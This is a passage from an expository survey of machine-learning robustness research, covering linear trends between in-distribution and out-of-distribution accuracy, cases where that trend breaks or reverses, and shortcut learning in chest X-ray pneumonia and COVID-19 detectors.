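The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the component of Δ along w. In two or three dimensions this component can be large, but in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the component is typically about 1/√d.

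Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the OOD probit differs from α/γ times the ID probit by at most

(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

In their simulation, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, so the slope is 0.7. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.5%. The table repeats this calculation for other accuracies.

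| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 times |

Among classifiers with 90% to 99% accuracy on the original test set, the more accurate ones lose fewer percentage points under distribution shift, but their error rates grow by a larger factor. At 99% accuracy, errors rise from one in 100 to one in 19, which a user accustomed to the original rate would notice.

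The simulation also used d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.032. With δ = 0.05, the theorem allows a deviation of 0.14 probits, so the classifier with 95% ID accuracy should score between about 84.5% and 90%. With 100 times as many dimensions, the allowed deviation would be a tenth as large. Extending the guarantee to 3,000 classifiers at once would raise the allowed deviation only to 0.24 probits.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest neighbours and random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) followed the same line in the simulation. The model does not match every real line because it has no offset, so it predicts that a classifier with 50% ID accuracy will also get 50% on the new data. On CIFAR-10.1, models lost about the same number of probits whatever their accuracy, which means the line has a slope near 1 and an offset of about −0.45. The simpler model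 from Recht and colleagues, which gives each network a skill and each image a difficulty, can produce such an offset.

### When the Gaussian model predicts no line

In the derivation, the noise changes by the same factor in every direction. If it doesn't, classifiers that were equally accurate before the shift can have very different accuracies after it. Suppose an input has two features. The first has a signal of 1 and noise with standard deviation 1, and the second has a signal of 0.1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of these features has a probit of 1, or 84% accuracy, whichever feature it uses. If we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both features, the first classifier falls to 81% and the second falls to 58%, because the new noise is much larger than the second feature's signal. If the noise variance of each feature had doubled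 instead, both classifiers would have fallen to 76%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. Plain random noise, which is independent at each pixel, was one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions with the weakest relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They compared it with noise of similar strength and the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so pixels that tend to vary together in the images also do so in the noise. R² was 0.44 with the plain noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

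The result supports the theory, since the researchers derived the prediction from the model and then changed only the structure of the noise. But it covers only one kind of corruption, and its fit of 0.93 is lower than the fit for fog, which involved no such matching. The same kinds of corruption also gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

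The line should also fail if someone chooses Δ with knowledge of the classifier. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the shift directly against one classifier and gave Δ a length of only 0.03, about ten times the component a random direction would typically have along w. This lowered the classifier's OOD accuracy by nearly half a probit. A classifier on the line at 95% ID and 87.5% OOD would drop to about 75% OOD. Something similar happens with adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has changed slightly to fool a network. Under one standard attack, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks get 0–10% of them right, while a specially trained network got about 65% right and still scored 91% on normal images.

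Finally, a model may have learned something about the shift from other data. When Miller and colleagues supplemented the simulated training data with 50 or 100 examples from a distribution related to the OOD test distribution, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers lay roughly on a separate line.

Pretraining moves networks off the usual line in some cases but not others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images did better on both old and new data, but stayed on the line. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks formed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera angle but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any CIFAR-10 training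 also left the usual line, as did CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images.

Miller and colleagues also found no precise line for tumour slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theory nor earlier ones can predict which real shifts will produce a line.

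### Models that get the same images right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) explain the line without assuming anything about the shape of the data. They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right.

If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets everything right that the weaker ones do, then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. These groups will have different sizes in a new dataset. The accuracy gap between the first two models will be the new size of the second group, and the gap between the last two will be the new size of the third. If both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the three models lie exactly on a straight line when new accuracy is plotted against original accuracy,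 and the line's slope is that factor.

Real models are not perfectly nested, so Mania and Sra measured how often the weaker model of a pair is right on an image that the stronger one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their errors independently, this would happen on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of images. Among the 66 ImageNet models they studied, the rate was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs.

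They also measured how much the groups changed in size between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Across all sets of three models, a group shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, with a margin of less than one percentage point of the images. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every image that a weaker one gets right. Changes within these limits can then put the middle model at most 5.5 percentage points off the line through the other two. Allowing the weaker model of each pair to be right where the stronger is wrong, on up to 5% of all images, raises this maximum to 8.4 points. Drawing the line between the three points instead of through two of them halves both figures.

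Both conditions are necessary for the argument. With nested models but no limit on the shift, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could become 50%, 90% and 90%. If the models made independent errors, a shift within the limits measured for ImageNet-V2 could change the same three accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, making the middle model the worst.

The ImageNet models lie closer to a line than the argument requires. The largest deviation from a linear fit is 4.4 points on ordinary axes and 1 point on probit axes. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit might be "a fortuitous consequence" of how the models fall within their limits. Two straight segments on ordinary axes fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998 for the probit fit.

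This explanation is more general than the Gaussian one, and its conditions can be checked on real models, though only with labelled data from the new setting. The explanation does not show why different models get the same images right. Mania and Sra say they do not know whether the cause is the training data, the model designs or something else.

### Lines in random-feature regression

In a random-feature model, the first layer of the network keeps its random starting weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. The model is simple enough to analyze exactly. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies such a network when it predicts a number from Gaussian inputs. The shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction, but not the correct answer for a given input.

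They proved that, in the limit of very large networks and datasets,

new error = constant + slope × old error

as the number of random features varies. The result holds exactly when there are more features than training examples and no penalty on large weights. With fewer features than examples, the relation is strongly curved. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, proved that a penalty on large weights makes the relation only approximately linear.

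Tripuraneni and colleagues also connect the slope to the kind of shift. They call a shift hard if the new data vary relatively less in the directions where the training data vary most, since a model learns those directions best. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. They found the same pattern in ImageNet accuracies. The slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for the images that annotators agreed on most.

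This theory and the Gaussian one cover different sets of models, so they need not conflict, even though a change of covariance can destroy the line in the Gaussian one. Miller and colleagues considered linear classifiers with any weights, while Tripuraneni and colleagues varied only the width of a single design. When only one number varies, the errors on the old and new distributions must form a curve, and Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that it is straight. Their theorem does not explain why a random forest and a ResNet should lie on the same line. It also concerns squared errors, whereas the lines in the experiments relate the probits of accuracies.

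### The slope and offset require labels

None of these theories predicts the slope and offset for a real shift. The slope in the Gaussian model is α/γ, but nobody knows α or γ for photographs from a new camera. Slope and offset also differ between shifts, so a line from one shift can't simply be reused for another. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line for shifts similar to those that already show one, but that doesn't imply it will be the same line.

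Fitting the line for a new setting therefore requires labeled examples from that setting and several models of different accuracy to run on them. Suppose a park labels 1,000 photographs from its new cameras. It can then measure its own model's accuracy directly, without the line, and the standard error will be about 1.1 points if the accuracy is near 85%. The line is useful when the park considers a later model, because it can estimate that model's accuracy on the new photographs from its known ID accuracy without running the test again. The linear pattern also helps in choosing among models before any labels exist, because wherever the slope is positive and the fit is tight, the model with the best ID accuracy should be among the best on the new data.

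*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) identifies the need for labels as the main obstacle to using the line in practice. It builds on a method that estimates the line from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data.

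## Tumour slides from a new hospital: where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no precise line on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue slides from breast cancer patients. A model classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain any tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the OOD test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

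Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on this task. Among those with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. A straight line accounted for only 40% of the variation in OOD accuracy, compared with about 99% for most of the CIFAR-10 shifts.

### Looking for the cause of the scatter

Miller and colleagues changed the training in several ways to see whether the points would fall closer to a line. The table gives R² for individual training runs and for averages over ten runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

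| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using ID data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using separate OOD data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Under standard training, averaging ten runs left the scatter unchanged, whereas it would have reduced scatter that came mainly from chance differences between runs. Some kinds of model must therefore do consistently better at the new hospital than others with the same in-distribution accuracy.

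Randomly changing the colours of the training patches, to imitate differences in staining, helped the most. This raised OOD accuracy on average and made OOD accuracy much more predictable, which suggests many of the other models relied on colours specific to the training hospitals. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so nobody knows whether the line would extend to weaker ones. Early stopping on ID data also helped, but Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

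Part of the scatter may come from the test set. The new hospital supplied only ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike, so thousands of patches contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Miller and colleagues imitated this with the airplane and cat images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They varied the number of original images per class and made altered copies to reach a test set of 10,000. The points scattered widely with one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew into the hundreds. Repetitive training data had much less effect. A model that fails on these ten slides might therefore do better on the hospital's next ten.

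### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified, since 3 and 7 solve it, and so do 5 and 5. The choice of solution matters a great deal if a later task depends on x alone.

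One model for tumour slides might rely on the shape of the cells and another on the shade of the stain. If both cues work at the training hospitals, the two models can have the same ID accuracy. Only the first will still work at a hospital with a different stain, and the developers can't tell from the held-out score which one they have.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data, where a model can reach the best possible ID accuracy only by using a feature that will fail later, such as the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. In that case, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. With underspecification, a model that avoids the unreliable feature could have scored just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

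D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models with changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some tests measured accuracy on shifted data or on each subgroup separately, and others changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed. Models with nearly equal held-out accuracy performed differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had found the same with BERT, an early language model. Copies trained with different seeds scored about equally on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but very differently on a test built to expose superficial strategies.

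Underspecification explains how models that score 95% on held-out data can perform so differently at a new hospital. On Camelyon17, random seeds explain only part of the variation, because the scatter remained after averaging over them. Architecture also matters there, and the held-out score is no better a guide to its effects than to those of the seed.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

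Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested many more datasets, which helps show whether Camelyon17 is a rare exception. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, they looked for lines in 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets drawn from 36 image datasets. They took networks of nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and trained more than 31,000 versions on the new tasks. Some versions were trained on all the available training images, and others on only 100 or 10 per class.

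They describe four typical patterns in the plots of OOD against ID accuracy:

- a rising line, as in the earlier studies;
- a vertical line, where models with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different OOD accuracies;
- a horizontal line near zero, where no model does well on the new data, whatever its ID accuracy;
- a cloud with no clear trend.

Wenzel and colleagues argue that a vertical line does not simply mean the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If some networks were better in general, the same ones should rank highest on every pair of datasets, but the order seemed largely random.

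They also ran a factor analysis, which explains many measurements in terms of a few hidden quantities. One factor accounted for most of the variation in ID accuracy, accuracy on artificially corrupted images (such as blurred or noisy copies) and resistance to adversarial attacks. A separate factor appeared almost only in the OOD measurements. This second factor would have been unnecessary if ID accuracy determined OOD accuracy. The result also suggests that accuracy on corrupted images adds little information about performance on real new data.

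Even so, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure that requires only the original dataset, though accuracy on a different OOD dataset for the same task predicted it better still. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling line, which would mean that models with higher ID accuracy did systematically worse on the new data. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy.

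### A trade-off that appears during training

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disputed this conclusion in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of the DenseNet-121 network that the makers of the benchmark had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new seeds, and saved the result after each of ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

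The procedure was then repeated with a method that deliberately makes classifiers differ. It trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty when two of them are sensitive to the same features, which pushes them to rely on different features. This produced another 24,000 classifiers.

When each network was plotted separately, the ordinary classifiers for most of the ten networks formed a short falling line, with slightly higher ID accuracy going with lower OOD accuracy. The deliberately diverse classifiers extended this trend over a much wider range. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell, so the classifier with the highest ID accuracy was not the most accurate at the new hospital.

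To explain why others had missed this, Teney and colleagues replotted their results with only the ordinary classifiers after the tenth pass and all ten networks in one plot. The falling lines gave way to a vertical line like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The trend within each network had come largely from the length of training, and the large differences between networks hid it. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies tried many architectures but too few kinds of behaviour, since different architectures often learn to rely on the same features.

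They then tested five more datasets with standard training methods, without the method that forces classifiers to differ. They used ten seeds and recorded accuracy after every pass, and report falling trends to some extent in four of the five:

- In sorting the abstracts of scientific preprints by subject, with test abstracts from a different period, the trade-off was clear.
- It was also clear in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the usual match between bird and background is reversed in the test images.
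- In detecting toxic online comments, it was pronounced when they trained the whole language model but minimal when they trained only the last layer.
- In classifying yearbook portraits from different decades as male or female, accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.
- In predicting whether patients would soon return to hospital, the relation was mostly positive.

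The figure of four out of five therefore overstates how common strong reversals are. Waterbirds was designed to contain the reversal, and the yearbook effect is small. Camelyon17 and the preprint abstracts are better evidence that a clear trade-off can occur in data that wasn't designed to produce one. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens.

Other methods, which build in knowledge about the slides, have beaten both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in this experiment, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task.

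If developers keep only the models with the best ID accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, they may discard the best models for the new setting. They also won't be able to tell, because the remaining models cover only a narrow range of ID accuracy. But developers need labelled OOD data to find where OOD accuracy peaks. Without it, they still have little better to go on than ID accuracy, so the advice from Wenzel and colleagues remains a reasonable default, though it is unsafe to follow in every case.

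### Memorising wrong labels

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Amartya Sanyal and colleagues found one way to turn a rising line into a falling one. They used a version of the satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicts the label. Such a feature is often called spurious because it helps on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They also corrupted each training label with probability one half. They then trained more than 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay, and tested them on the ordinary OOD satellite images.

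Among networks that had memorised the entire corrupted training set, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Without the wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, even though the regional clue was still there. They also rose together, though less tightly, when smaller networks, stronger weight penalties or early stopping prevented complete memorisation. The reversal in this experiment therefore required both wrong labels and complete memorisation.

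A similar experiment with handwritten digits used colour as the misleading clue. The trend was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

Sanyal and colleagues also proved a theorem about linear classifiers that helps to explain the result. In the theorem, some input features determine the correct label, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so it would not affect a classifier that ignored them. But a classifier that has to reproduce a wrong label must put some weight on the nuisance features, because the relevant features alone indicate the correct label.

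The theorem has three conditions:

1. The classifier gives each nuisance feature that it uses at least some minimum weight.
2. On average, the shift moves those features in the direction that counts against the classifier's original answer.
3. The classifier's scores are close enough to the threshold for the combined effect to change its answer.

Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when its score is above 0, and it gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each. The shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The score then falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. A positive example with a score of 3 falls to about −2 on average, so the classifier gets it wrong about 98% of the time. With only 25 nuisance features, the score would fall by 1.25 on average, and the prediction would almost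 never change.

More data can make this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of 1,000 examples has 10 wrong labels to memorise, while a set of 100,000 has 1,000. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy. But when some labels were wrong, larger sets also led the classifiers to use more nuisance features, which lowered OOD accuracy.

The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common, because a label error rate of one half is far higher than most developers would accept. Reversals can also have other causes, since Teney and colleagues found falling trends without adding wrong labels.

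### Reversals inside test sets that obey the line

Across models, accuracy on a new test set can rise with ID accuracy overall but fall with it on a large part of the set. Suppose one model has an ID accuracy of 80% and a second has 90%. On three-quarters of the new images, the first model scores 75% and the second 72%. On the remaining quarter, the first scores 50% and the second 80%. Overall, the first scores 69% and the second 74%, which matches their ID ranking even though the second model is less accurate on most of the images.

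Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. For a chosen subset size, the method looks for the examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, with a penalty if their sum strays from the chosen size.

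The most striking case was a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from one institution. Models trained on four other X-ray collections classified each image as normal or abnormal. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across the whole set, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total).

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset on which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It uses their detailed results, which give a weaker reversal for the X-rays than the headline figure. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

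| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Selected subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
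| Wildlife camera | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is true for most of the datasets, but for the sketches and one of the two hospitals, the rank correlation is positive at these sizes. The negative correlation found there without ranks probably depends on a few unusual models. At that hospital, both correlations are negative for a smaller subset of 15,000 patches.

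The correlations across the full sets of tumour patches are also much higher here than the roughly 0.63 that Miller and colleagues found (an R² of 0.40). The two studies used different models and possibly different hospitals, so the figures are not directly comparable. A few very weak models can also inflate a correlation, as they inflate R². For hospital 5, the correlation across all patches falls from 0.80 to 0.48 when it is calculated from ranks.

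A search through tens of thousands of images is bound to find some that weaker models happen to get right and stronger ones get wrong. To check whether this explained the reversal, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. The reversal still appeared in the final group, where it should have disappeared if it only reflected accidental errors of the models used in the search. In another check, they selected the examples with some families of architecture and tested them with others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

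The correlation did not reverse in random subsets of the X-rays. With 55,000 random images, it was 0.84. The reversed subsets were also not simply the hardest images. The correlation was again 0.84 for the 55,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong, although it was moderately negative for some smaller sets of hard X-rays, down to −0.44.

These checks make it unlikely that the reversals are accidents of the search, but they were run on held-out models, not held-out images. Assigning an X-ray to the subset requires its correct label and many models' answers, so a hospital cannot use the method to identify at-risk patients in advance. The patients' records offer only weak clues. In the category "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, prevalence was 68% in the selected subset and 61% in the whole set. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe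 what the selected photographs had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

A negative correlation also gives only the direction and tightness of a trend. It could be −0.9 even if the model with the best ID accuracy scores only a point or two lower on the new hospital's slides than the model with the worst, so it does not measure how much harm a hospital would do by choosing the former.

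The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images with text and can classify new images without further training. Those more accurate on the ID X-rays were also more accurate on the selected ones, with a correlation of 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models were not specially trained on the ID data, so both sets may have been equally new to them. They may also have seen both sets during training, since many of the datasets are public.

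### Subgroups, tables and the choice of benchmark

Sometimes the new data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions, as when a clinic's records cover mostly young patients but next year's patients are mostly old. In *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance Across Data Subpopulations* (2022), Weixin Liang and colleagues compared models' accuracy on different groups under such shifts and found that a straight line described the relation poorly. According to Teney and colleagues, the plots had a turning point, with a negative correlation among the models on one side and a positive correlation among those on the other.

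Most of the image shifts are covariate shifts, but tabular data about people often also undergo concept shift. The same job and level of education might go with a high income in one region and a modest one in another, so a model that fits the first region more accurately may not do better in the second. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that concept shifts were the most common, and that the strong relation between ID and OOD accuracy often did not hold under them.

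Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to test whether a training method has stopped a model from relying on spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that benchmarks with a clear line are the wrong ones for this purpose. If the spurious features are still useful in the OOD test data, a model that relies on them loses nothing, and a method that removes them cannot show any benefit. The paper works out conditions under which a shift does test for this reliance, and shows that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold.

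This could help explain why no special method consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks, a result that had puzzled researchers. Even if the argument is right, the lines may still be useful for predicting average accuracy under similar shifts.

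## Chest X-rays and shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures researchers had treated as separate problems stem from shortcut learning, their term for reliance on spurious features. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the training source but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Researchers also use "shortcut" for the feature the rule relies on.

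"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once position no longer indicated the class. A convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

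The shortcuts that networks learn are often simple. Networks that have mostly seen cows on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. On one dataset, the language model BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument by relying on the word "not".

A loss of accuracy on new data doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because the new data might be harder. Two chest X-ray studies went further and tested what the networks were using.

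### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

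AUC is the probability that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same held-out set. We can approximate this score from each hospital's share of the images. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80% of those without. If we draw one image from each group at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of draws, and the trivial model ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and the model is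 right half the time, which brings the total to about 0.86.

The hospital was also easy to identify from the images. A separate network trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because in a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

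The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. They built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
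| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new images from the same two hospitals, but they did no better on images from Indiana. The shortcut may even have lowered the Indiana scores, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the main experiment therefore arose mainly because the shortcut had inflated the combined score. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, close to the scores of networks trained on one hospital only (0.802 and 0.750). Its score in Indiana was no lower than either of its single-hospital scores. The developers could have discovered the inflation without outside data by scoring each hospital separately.

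Scoring a model separately on each hospital can still miss shortcuts within a hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% among the inpatient scans and 32.8% among the emergency scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

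### COVID-19 detectors that used image markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections was also a difference between positive and negative images.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used the same design. Its first dataset combined 408 positive images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second used two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other. Guessing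 gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models lost as much performance. The positive images from papers might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

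Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows, image edges and shoulders. Generative networks trained to make images negative for the disease look positive, and the reverse, changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and borders too.

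Finally, they edited the X-rays, in one case swapping the markers of a positive and a negative patient. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive patient it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network would still have called that image positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None changed the positive image's output as much as the marker swap had, and only four did so for the negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. This also raised the estimate far more than random patches did, although the estimate stayed below 1%.

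These edits show that the markers affected the output, but not how much of the networks' overall performance depended on them. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of that performance came from real signs of disease. About half of it disappeared on the other dataset, and some of what remained could come from shortcuts that both datasets share. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either dataset. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex in both datasets, a network can use sex as a predictor and still perform well when tested on images from a new hospital.

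### Why networks learn the easy feature first

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. If two inputs predict the label equally well but one has values ten times as large, the same error changes that input's weight ten times as much. Each unit of change in that weight also changes the output ten times as much, so the larger input's contribution grows 100 times as fast at first. Once the network uses that input to get most of the training answers right, little error remains to drive learning of the other input. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that the usual classification loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

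In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less predictive. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging its values.

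The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did. With the shortcut enlarged 64 times, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. The excess was larger in networks with more layers. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. An image network also relied too much on the colour of a large circle when the colour of a smaller square was the better predictor. This could help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which fill more of a picture than the object does.

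*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result for a harder kind of core feature, an XOR, where the label depends on whether two inputs match and neither input is informative alone. A two-layer network can learn this feature from a certain amount of data, but the same amount is not enough when the data also contain a simple linear shortcut.

### Predicting which feature wins

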